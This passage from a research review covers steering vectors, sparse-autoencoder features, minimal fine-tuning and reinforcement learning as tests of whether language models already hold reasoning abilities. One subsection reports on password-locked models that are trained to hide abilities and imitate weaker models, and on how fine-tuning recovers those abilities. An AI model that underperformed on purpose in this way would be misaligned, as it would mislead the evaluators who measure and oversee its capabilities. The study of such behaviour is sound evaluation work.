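They tested 248 of the remaining features using another language model. For each feature, this model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the feature, and reworded real reasoning to keep the feature inactive. The first kind of text counted as successful if the feature's activation reached half of its highest value on the original reasoning, and the second kind if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that value. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or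 "We are given".

This is good evidence that comparing reasoning with other text mostly finds features tied to style, but weaker evidence that no reasoning features exist. The language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and without an example of a feature that passes the test, it's hard to know whether a genuine reasoning feature would pass. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning could be spread over many features.

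The steering experiments used only three features, all in Gemma-3-12B. None improved accuracy on competition mathematics or GPQA, and one lowered the GPQA score from 37.9 to 13.6 percent.

The two studies are compatible because they chose their features differently. Ma and colleagues used the highest activation anywhere in a passage, whereas He and colleagues used activation at the first step of a reply and kept only features that improved answers. He and colleagues also tested wording by asking the model to restate the problem using words like "First" and "Therefore" but without calculating anything. Their feature was less active then than when the model gave only an answer. This rules out the possibility that the feature simply responds to those words, but Ma and colleagues' results suggest that a feature can pass one such test and fail another.

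### Medical errors that steering did not correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied errors that a model seemed able to avoid. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times with written reasoning. When at least six of the ten answers to a question were right, Liu called the long wrong replies "overthinking". These made up 31 percent of all wrong replies, so correcting them all would have raised the model's accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

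A probe on the last token of a finished reply distinguished overthinking from correct replies with 81.5 percent accuracy. Distinguishing overthinking from other errors was much harder. A probe did this with 71.6 percent accuracy, compared with 66.7 percent for always guessing the more common kind of error.

Liu then tried 29 steering set-ups on 1,273 new questions. They included mean differences, probe weights, several layers at once and up to five directions at a time. The table gives some of the results, along with other ways of changing the answers:

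| Method | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Direction for the detected kind of error | −0.2 |
| The same, at three layers | +0.2 |
| The same, at five layers | −1.6 |
| Shared direction from wrong to correct replies | −12.1 |
| Removing the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Removing random directions | +0.3 |
| Small network trained to edit the states | +2.8 |
| Most common of ten answers | +7.4 |

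The interventions did affect the model's output. In three set-ups Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38 to 56 percent of the answers, but it damaged at least as many as it corrected. Liu also used the same code to steer the model's tendency to refuse requests. The 95 percent interval for the first row runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points, which is consistent with a small benefit but not with correcting most of the overthinking.

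Liu suggests that the error signal shares directions with the computation that produces correct answers, so changing one disturbs the other. About 88 percent of the average error direction lay along the shared difference between correct and wrong replies. The damage from removing the overthinking direction fits this account, but it also fits the simpler possibility that the direction is part of correct reasoning. The trained network did slightly better, perhaps because it could change each state differently, but it still turned 104 correct answers into wrong ones while correcting 140.

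At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, a probe could hardly tell overthinking from other errors (54.4 percent, where guessing gives 50). Most of the signal therefore arises while the model writes, and it may only reflect an error that has already happened. A state can also show that an answer is wrong without containing the right one. That is enough to correct the answer to a yes-or-no question, but not to a medical question with several options.

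Even reading correctness from the model's internal states had limited success on new questions. A probe trained for this had an AUC of 0.610, which was above chance and compared with 0.569 for the best of five confidence measures from a single run. The model's written confidence predicted correctness about as well. When the model was asked to state it as a percentage, the AUC was 0.635, although this request also made its answers less accurate.

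### States that no prompt produces

When steering works, it may do so by putting the model in a state that it never enters without steering. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that this is nearly always the case. "Non-surjective" here means that prompts can produce only some of the possible states.

A model with a maximum input length can receive only a finite number of prompts. At a given layer, each token of each prompt produces one state, so the states that prompts can produce are separate points in a continuous space. Adding a random vector to one of these points has zero probability of moving it exactly onto another.

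Real steering vectors are not random, because researchers compute them from the model's own states. For these, the proof adapts the argument that Nikolaou and colleagues used to show that different prompts lead to different states. It takes the squared distance between a steered state and the ordinary state of any other prompt:

g(weights) = ‖ordinary state − (state before steering + v)‖²

The vector v is a very smooth function of the weights, so g is too. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which g is not zero. Nikolaou and colleagues' argument then applies as before, including to trained models.

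The proof for mean differences requires at least two texts in each set. With one text in each, adding v to the second text's state would give exactly the first text's state, which is patching. Someone could also choose a vector that makes the state match another prompt's state at one token, but the states would then almost surely differ at the next token.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a smooth activation function, such as the widely used GELU. It doesn't cover the rounding in real computers, although a model rounded to four bits behaved as expected in the experiments.

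A more important limit is that the theorem concerns only whether states are exactly equal. Adding a steering vector scaled down by a factor of a billion would also lead to a state that no prompt can produce, but it would hardly ever change a word of the output. The theorem therefore has to be combined with evidence about how far steered states are from ordinary ones.

Mishra and colleagues looked for that evidence in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They tried every token in the vocabulary at each position to find a prompt with matching states. The search recovered the original prompt from ordinary states but failed at the first token with steered states. The closest tokens mostly spelled out the original prompt, so steering had moved the states away from that prompt without bringing them close to another of the same length. Longer prompts with up to 64 worked examples could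 produce behaviour similar to steering, but their states were further from the steered states than the plain prompt's were. Steering can therefore lead to behaviour that a prompt can also produce, even when no prompt can reach the steered state.

Changing a prompt can also change the distances between a model's internal states, which adding the same vector to every state cannot do. For example, when the instruction changes from naming a story's topic to naming its emotion, the states of stories with the same emotion move closer together. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) fitted increasingly flexible maps from a model's states under one prompt to its states under another, in three language models and three models that also accept images. Adding one vector already made the answers more like those under the second prompt. The first kind of map that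 nearly reproduced the new arrangement of states was an affine one, in which each number in the new state can be a weighted sum of all the numbers in the old state plus a constant.

One test of whether steering reveals an existing ability is whether any prompt produces the same behaviour. This seems more workable than requiring a prompt to produce the same internal state, a test that almost no steering would pass. For step-by-step reasoning, a prompt can produce the same behaviour. If no prompt does, the model may have an ability that no user can reach, or the intervention may have supplied part of it.

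Which of these is more plausible depends on how much information the direction could carry. One vector used for 1,000 questions can contain an instruction, a preference for YES or something about the task that the researchers' labels supplied, but it can't contain all the answers. Mehrafarin and Konstas built rotations separately for each question, and those could carry much more, including the answer.

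### What steering costs

A steering vector can improve one behaviour and damage others, as the GPQA scores in Gemma-3-12B showed. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured this damage for mean-difference steering in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The seven behaviours included sycophancy, refusal and making things up. Raj tried to increase and decrease each one in each model, which gave 56 cases.

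For each case, Raj chose the layer with the largest effect on the behaviour and then the strongest useful setting that kept losses on three general tests within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 points. To be cautious, the limit applied to the lower end of the confidence interval. Raj then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions:

| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable setting | Still within the limit and effective on new questions |
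|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

The effects on behaviour mostly carried over, averaging about 12 percentage points. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect, so the effects depended on direction as well as length. Most settings that failed the 1-point limit did so on the general tests. With about 1,200 to 1,500 questions per test, however, the confidence interval can exceed one point, so some of these settings may have done no real harm.

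Abilities outside the three tests were less protected. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 points. Raj used only 64 GSM8K questions, and the loss was statistically significant in just 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is more reliable than any single result. The loss still matters for studies that use steering to reveal an ability, because the same steering may hide another.

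The effects measured with two fixed answers also did not always carry over to free text. Raj had another language model rate replies from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Making things up | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering against made-up content produced as much of it as steering towards it.

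### How predictable success is

Fan and colleagues produced 1.4 million steered replies to find out when steering works. They combined 50 prompts with 150 target concepts, from "response contains emojis" to the persona of a caring friend. An attempt counted as a success if the reply showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. Between 11 and 23 percent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method. These rates are averages over all steering strengths, including many that were bound to be too weak or too strong, so careful tuning would raise them.

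The useful range of steering strengths varied by concept and, to a lesser degree, by prompt. Simple formatting, such as emojis or capital letters, was harder to steer than tone or persona.

Fan and colleagues then compared the states with and without steering over the first six tokens of a reply, and trained a classifier to predict from them whether the steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. The strength of the steering was also an input. For mean-difference steering, the classifier's average F1 score over the three outcomes was about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.7 on new ones. (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) Excessive steering was the easiest outcome to recognise. Successful steering was the hardest, and was often misclassified as too weak.

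The classifier's most useful inputs described whether the change in the states still pointed along the steering direction in later layers. The distance the states had moved was less useful. Trying up to 20 strengths in the classifier's order found a working strength about 98 percent as often as trying every strength, with about 11 percent as many generated tokens.

The range of useful strengths is often narrow, so failure at one strength is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Liu's null result is more convincing because it covers five strengths and several kinds of direction. But Liu used the same strength for all questions in each set-up, whereas Fan and colleagues' search could use a different one for each prompt. That search also needs a judge to recognise success, and for a medical question the judge would have to know the answer.

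## Fine-tuning as a test of whether an ability was already there

Steering tests one direction at a time, and someone has to find that direction first. Fine-tuning uses gradient descent to search for a useful change, which then stays in the model. If a very small change or a few examples produce a large gain, the model probably had most of the ability already, because so little training could hardly have created it.

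The weakness of this inference is that the model may have lacked only something trivial. A model that can do long division will still fail a test if it writes the result where the grading program doesn't check, or stops before reaching the result. It may also fail because it answers immediately instead of writing out the steps. A small change could fix any of these problems, but the improvement would be little evidence about the model's arithmetic.

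### Counting the bits in a change

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give the inference a formal version. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score δ when it can use the model's weights:

C(T at score δ | weights) = the minimum length of any program P that scores at least δ

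The program can contain a prompt, training examples or additional weights, all in compressed form. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the tested pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of one of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 percent.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so any program researchers find gives only an upper bound on that length. A short program is evidence that the model already contains most of what the task requires, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

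*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information a model absorbs from its training examples. The measure adds up the bits needed to encode the labels one after another while the model learns, then subtracts the bits the finished model would need for the same labels. If a model guesses on the first five yes-or-no questions, at one bit each, and predicts every later answer perfectly, it has absorbed 5 bits. If it had guessed on the first 500, it would have absorbed 500 bits. *Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models and reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level.

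A change of format also takes few bits, however. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, through reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained one sparse autoencoder on states from all the checkpoints, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. The features that training strengthened mostly concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the marks around formulas. Du and colleagues then added these features to the original model without training it:

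| | Original model (%) | With the features added (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correct and in the required tags | 5.0 | 19.2 | 17.5 |
| Reply uses the required tags | 9.2 | 60.0 | 53.3 |

Accuracy changed much less when the grader ignored the tags. The original model had often reached the right answer, and both interventions mainly made it put that answer inside the tags. Another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent even when tags were ignored, so formatting explains the early gain better than the later one.

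### Low-rank adaptation and a 26-byte update

A typical layer multiplies the internal state by a weight matrix W. If the state has 4,096 numbers and the output does too, W has about 16.8 million entries. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

A has r columns and B has r rows. With r = 1, there are 8,192 numbers to train, and the added part depends on only one direction of the state and changes the output along only one direction. Across all the layers of an eight-billion-parameter model, even this smallest setting involves training about three million numbers.

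Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the method much further. They started from a variant that first breaks W down into its strongest input and output directions, V and U, with their strengths Σ. It then trains only a small matrix R that recombines them:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

The paper's own version, TinyLoRA, builds R as a weighted sum of fixed random matrices, R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …, and trains only the weights v₁, v₂ and so on. Layers can share these weights, so the whole update can consist of 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each.

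Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model writes four solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce solutions from a dataset.

| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning (%) | Supervised training (%) |
|---|---|---|
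| 0 | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

A gain of 15 points on the 1,319 test problems means about 198 more correct answers. The 26-byte update holds 208 bits, and a three-digit answer takes about 10 bits, so the update could store only about 20 answers, even if the model had seen the test problems in training. But a good language model can compress English to roughly one bit per character, so the update has room for an instruction of a sentence or two, such as to work in steps, check the result and end with the number. This fits the explanation Morris and colleagues suggest, that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers.

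The size of the gain is less clear. In another table in the same paper, the model scores 88.2 percent on GSM8K before training and 91.8 percent after training 13 numbers on harder problems. The first score comes from earlier work with a different set-up, so as many as 12 of the 15 points may come from the prompt, the answer format or the grading. Averaged over GSM8K and five harder sets, training 13 numbers raised accuracy from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2 percent. The starting scores again come from the earlier work, so the set-up may also explain part of these gains.

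Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, though one reached 85 percent with about 500. Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen models need about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models, and mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. If it had, the ability would still have come before the fine-tuning, but part of it might be memory of those problems.

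The advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised training has two possible explanations. Morris and colleagues propose that supervised training makes the model learn the wording of the solutions along with the useful part, and 13 trained parameters can't store that much detail. A reward carries at most one bit per solution, indicating whether it is correct. The other explanation is that supervised training may have done worse because the model didn't write the solutions itself. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions would show whether the method or the source of the text makes the difference.

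The figure of 26 bytes is the size of the finished update and doesn't include the computation used to train it. Three passes over 7,500 problems with four solutions each come to 90,000 solutions, and Morris and colleagues repeated the training with seven learning rates and three random seeds. Harding and Sharadin judge how minimal fine-tuning is by the computation it took, and by that standard this update is far less minimal than its size suggests.

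### Training an edit to the states

Fine-tuning can also leave the weights alone. In representation fine-tuning, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2024, researchers train an edit to the internal states at chosen layers and positions, usually a few tokens of the prompt. With a single direction v of length 1, the edit to a state h is

new state = h + (w · h + b − v · h) v

where training sets v, w and b. This is the formula for swapping one direction between two runs, except that the new value along v comes from the learned sum w · h + b instead of from another run.

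The edit can repair failures that a fixed steering vector can't. In the invented model for divisibility, the margin between YES and NO was the first number of the state plus the third, so an answer recorded only in the second number had no effect on the margin. A fixed vector shifts every margin by the same amount. If training sets v to (1, 0, 0), w to (0, 1, −1) and b to 0, the edit replaces the first number with the second minus the third, and the margin then equals the second number.

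Training fits w to labelled examples, which makes w a linear probe. The edit therefore needs the same control as a probe, a run on an untrained network.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues tested fine-tuning on models whose hidden abilities were known in advance. They trained language models to use certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. When they then fine-tuned the locked models without the password, a few good demonstrations were often enough to bring the ability back.

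Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared several methods on models of this kind. Fine-tuning worked best. Giving worked examples or writing the start of the reply for the model worked fairly well, but steering did not. So when steering fails to improve a model's answers, as in Liu's experiments on medical questions, the model may still have the ability.

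Locked models, which have been fine-tuned to hide an ability they have, test whether further fine-tuning can recover it. Testing whether fast improvement proves that an ability was already present requires models that lack the ability. The lock may also be easier to undo than a natural failure, because fine-tuning created it.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* compares Qwen2.5-Instruct models of different sizes, each trained on the same 29 written solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The 32-billion-parameter model improved substantially. The models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved only slightly or got worse, although they did get better at predicting such text. They had apparently picked up some of the style without the benefit, so the larger model must have had something that the smaller ones lacked. This difference is better evidence for an existing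 ability than the small size of the training set alone.

### A base model steered by its trained counterpart

If training only teaches a model when to use skills it already has, researchers could supply the timing instead. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, 2026) tested this with nine pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained to reason at length.

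They first averaged the reasoning model's internal states over each sentence it wrote and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. The final versions had only 5 to 15 features, each standing for a kind of sentence, such as "Performing Calculations" or "Problem Decomposition". For each kind, they trained one steering vector in the base model, along with a small network that sets its strength. They trained the vector at points in the reasoning model's text where the base model would have written a different token, adjusting it to make the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token.

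To answer a new question, the base model writes and the reasoning model reads along. As long as both would choose the same next token, nothing happens. When they differ, the autoencoder identifies the kind of sentence from the reasoning model's state, and the matching vector steers the base model for that token. The score is the share of the accuracy gap that this hybrid closes:

share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

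| Base model | How its counterpart learned to reason | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) | 1,000 other MATH problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | reinforcement learning | 83 | 95 | 107 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 71 | 83 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | reinforcement learning | 88 | 50 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | reinforcement learning | 94 | 60 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1's solutions | −3 | 6 | −9 |
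| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1's solutions | −3 | 1 | −6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 22 | 18 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 32 | 15 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | both (QwQ-32B) | 29 | 14 | 16 |

The average is 76 percent for models trained with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues give 11 percent for models trained on another model's solutions, but the four models trained only this way average 8.5 percent. The 11 percent figure seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training.

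Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms that the base model already has, whereas training on another model's solutions adds new ones. The best support comes from the 32-billion-parameter pairs, which share a base model and end up about equally accurate. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that, even for these pairs, a low score could mean that this way of training vectors fails to capture the other model's style.

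The prompts make the high scores harder to interpret. The base model and the hybrid saw only the question, while the reasoning models were also asked to reason step by step. The same request might therefore have closed part of the gap without any steering. Running the base model with that request would test this, but that comparison is missing.

### What the live signals contribute

The counterpart also guides the hybrid's steering at every token. Venhoff and colleagues tested the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter reinforcement-learning pairs with parts of the method replaced by random choices. In these pairs, the full method recovered about 77 percent of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. With a random category at each point, recovery fell to between 20 and 28 percent. With steering at random positions, it was −8 percent in the smaller model and 28 percent in the larger. Random directions made both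 hybrids worse than the plain base model. The vectors alone are therefore not enough, and most of the recovery depends on the categories and positions the counterpart selects during the run.

A rough count casts doubt on Venhoff and colleagues' argument that so few vectors on so few tokens can't carry enough information to produce correct answers by themselves. In a 500-token reply with steering at 50 tokens, the choice of positions can carry about 230 bits, and the choice among ten categories adds about 166 across those positions. The total is almost 400 bits for one question, nearly twice the size of the update that Morris and colleagues used for all questions.

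The vectors are probably too imprecise to specify a number. But the reasoning model's predictions may differ from the base model's exactly when the base model is about to make a mistake, so the timing of the vectors can convey mathematical knowledge as well as a habit of reasoning. Choosing the positions and categories with a classifier that uses only the base model's states would remove this help.

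Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, separated timing from content more directly. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside a version trained by reinforcement learning on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The base model wrote as usual except where the two models' most probable tokens differed, at about 4 percent of positions. At those positions, the combined system used the trained model's token.

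| Method | Correct on one attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| The same, with its own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7 |
| Trained model's token wherever the models disagree | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

A single opening word recovered about a third of the gain, which fits the idea that much of what reasoning training changes is how a reply begins. Where the two models disagreed, using the base model's best token instead of sampling added only 1.5 points. Using the trained model's token there added another 3.7 points, so the trained model contributed better tokens as well as identifying where the choice of token mattered.

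Fixed rules did not reproduce the effect either. The trained model writes "Wait" much more often than the base model, but forcing the word at set points lowered accuracy to 4.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues examined successful replies to 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three quarters of the replacements in those replies were ordinary changes of wording, and about 2 percent were words such as "Alright" and "Wait".

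### A direction that only the trained model uses

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, which is when a reasoning model writes "Wait" and tries another approach. They ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B and the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions over the same reasoning texts. For each model, they took the average state about 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began and subtracted the overall average state.

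The base model's direction and the trained model's direction were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74, where 1 would mean the same direction. Adding either one to the trained model made it backtrack by about the same amount, but neither made the base model backtrack. The direction also did not directly raise the logit of "wait", so later layers must turn it into backtracking.

Ward and colleagues infer that fine-tuning repurposed a representation that was already there. That is plausible, but the similarity alone is weak evidence, because the trained model started from the base model's weights and many of its directions will have stayed nearly the same. The steering results are stronger evidence, and suggest that the base model had an input for backtracking but not the connection from that input to the behaviour. Venhoff and colleagues studied the same pair of models, and their vectors recovered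 almost none of the accuracy gap between the two.

The direction also appears in much text without backtracking, and the trained model sometimes backtracks without it. Random noise also increased the use of "Wait", but by less. Ward and colleagues studied only this one reasoning model and suspect that several directions work together.

### Whether reinforcement learning extends a model's reach

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model can already do, the base model should solve the same problems when it gets more attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance for k attempts is

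pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem 10 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90 percent but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

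Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics set, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of problems it can solve, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions can widen that range. If they are right, the base models already wrote correct solutions occasionally, so the ability could be found without access to internal states, unlike the answers that Gekhman and colleagues' models never wrote in 1,000 attempts.

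The main objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right answer about 23 percent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and reports gains from reinforcement learning for every number of attempts.

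To check whether correct answers were just lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that models rarely got right. The base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and to five of the six clear cases on AIME. These samples are small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

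Du and colleagues looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. But the base model already solved these problems 23.5 percent of the time on a single attempt, so they were a fairly easy test of what it could solve.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models, which could already reason at length. Yang divided each gain in accuracy into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right once finished, and reach. Reach counts the problems that the trained model solved but the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the problems where the reverse was true. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82 percent of the change. When Yang gave the starting models up to 64,000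 tokens, they closed most of that gap without further training. Where the starting models already had enough tokens, training mainly made them more reliable.

Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about five (3.5 percent) held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. This is strong evidence for these models, which have at most 32 billion parameters, but it doesn't establish what much larger training runs do.

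With 256 attempts on AIME, Zhang and colleagues' combined system solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.6 percent for the base model and 61.4 percent for the trained model. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model was not quite (95 percent interval −0.3 to 10.7 points). The trained model's choices may therefore be useful on problems that it rarely solves itself because its own replies have become too uniform.

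*The Invisible Leash* (2025) also finds that current methods mostly preserve the range of solutions a base model can reach. It describes an opposing view that this happens only where the base model was well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add much more elsewhere.

The training signal helps explain why reach grows so little. Common methods compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the better ones. If the chance of success is one in a thousand, a group of eight attempts contains a correct one only 0.8 percent of the time, and otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can learn from rewards on such problems only after some structure is added from outside, and that a curriculum (a planned order of training problems) can take a model beyond the abilities of its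 base model. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' conclusion, which is about current methods.

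## Written reasoning: what the output adds to a single pass

When a model reasons in writing, it reads each token back in before computing the next, so the text feeds into later computation as well as reporting on the model's internal states. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 907 mostly easy competition math problems. It solved 45 percent when it had to answer at once and 91 percent when it could reason in writing first. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the extra computation only makes usable the information that was already present.

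### Why a fixed number of layers limits serial work

In a model with 60 layers, a state after layer 20 depends on the states after layer 19 at the same and earlier positions, those depend on the states after layer 18, and so on down. Between the question and the next token, the model can therefore perform at most 60 layers of steps that each need the previous result. A longer question gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but doesn't raise this limit.

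Each written token becomes input to the first layer at the next position, so that layer can use a result that took all 60 layers to compute. After t written tokens, the longest sequence of dependent steps is 60 × (t + 1) layers.

Suppose a text describes five cups in a row and lists a series of swaps, such as "swap the first and the fourth". A model can find the final order by writing down the order after every swap. Each line depends only on the previous line and one swap, so a few layers are enough however long the list is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses the general form of this task, rearranging five objects, as an example of what written steps make possible.

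Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the number of written tokens matters for an input of length n:

| Written tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve |
| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
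| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n³ | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The first row comes from their earlier work. The others follow from a general result, in which CoT(t) stands for the problems that some transformer can solve with t written tokens:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors on the right

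The proof of the left side uses a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, one step per token. Each token records what the machine writes and which way it moves. The transformer adds up the past moves to find the machine's current place on its tape, then uses attention to retrieve what the machine last wrote there.

This construction assumes that each attention head averages equally over the tokens with the highest score, that a token can't attend to itself, and that a layer can rescale a chosen part of the state. The upper limits don't depend on these assumptions. Both the construction and the upper limits allow numerical precision to grow with the logarithm of the text length. The claim that a single pass can't solve the cup problem also depends on the widely believed conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems that contains it.

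The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. They also concern inputs of every length, so they rule out very little for a particular question. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then pair up the results, and so on. Ten rounds would cover 1,024 swaps, and a model with 60 layers may well have room for them.

The intermediate steps can also be internal states instead of words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes results showing that looped transformers, which pass their internal states through the same layers repeatedly, can carry out any deterministic computation that a written chain can, in the same number of rounds. The extra serial computation comes from feeding results back into the model, which ordinary language models do through text.

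### What current models solve in one pass

Newer models can do much more without writing than Opus 4.5 could. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with an instruction to give the final answer as its very first token:

| Test, no written reasoning | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Following a chain of up to 10 entries in a list | 100 |
| School mathematics (GSM1k) | 97 |
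| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 89 |
| Competition mathematics | 77 |
| Sudoku | 31 |
| Crosswords | 24 |
| KenKen number puzzles | 15 |

The 897 competition problems appear to come from Greenblatt's collection. If so, Astra solved 77 percent of them without written reasoning, compared with 45 percent for Opus 4.5. A failure without writing may therefore reflect one model's training and size more than any limit on single passes. The weak results on number puzzles would make sense if filling a grid takes many dependent steps, although crosswords are hard for other reasons too.

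Memorised answers could explain some of the successes. Greenblatt found that, without reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 80 to 90 percent of the problems in well-known competition sets, and solved harder problems at least as often as easier ones. This suggests the model had seen the answers. Accuracy did fall with difficulty on Greenblatt's own collection, but that check covers the Claude models and not Astra.

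The same test also estimates Astra's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate is 15 to 40 minutes, but it depends heavily on an assumption about longer tasks. The horizon was 2.5 hours when fitted to the real tests alone. It fell to 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary tests with longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all.

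Outsiders also have to trust that Astra did not write out hidden reasoning. The service reported no reasoning tokens, and *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* adds that the model still gets some of the hardest multi-step questions wrong, which would be surprising if it were writing out hidden steps.

Questions that combine several facts are a more controlled test because the experimenter can choose the number of steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 percent. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 46 percent of two-step questions and 18 percent of three-step questions. No model did clearly better than chance on four-step questions.

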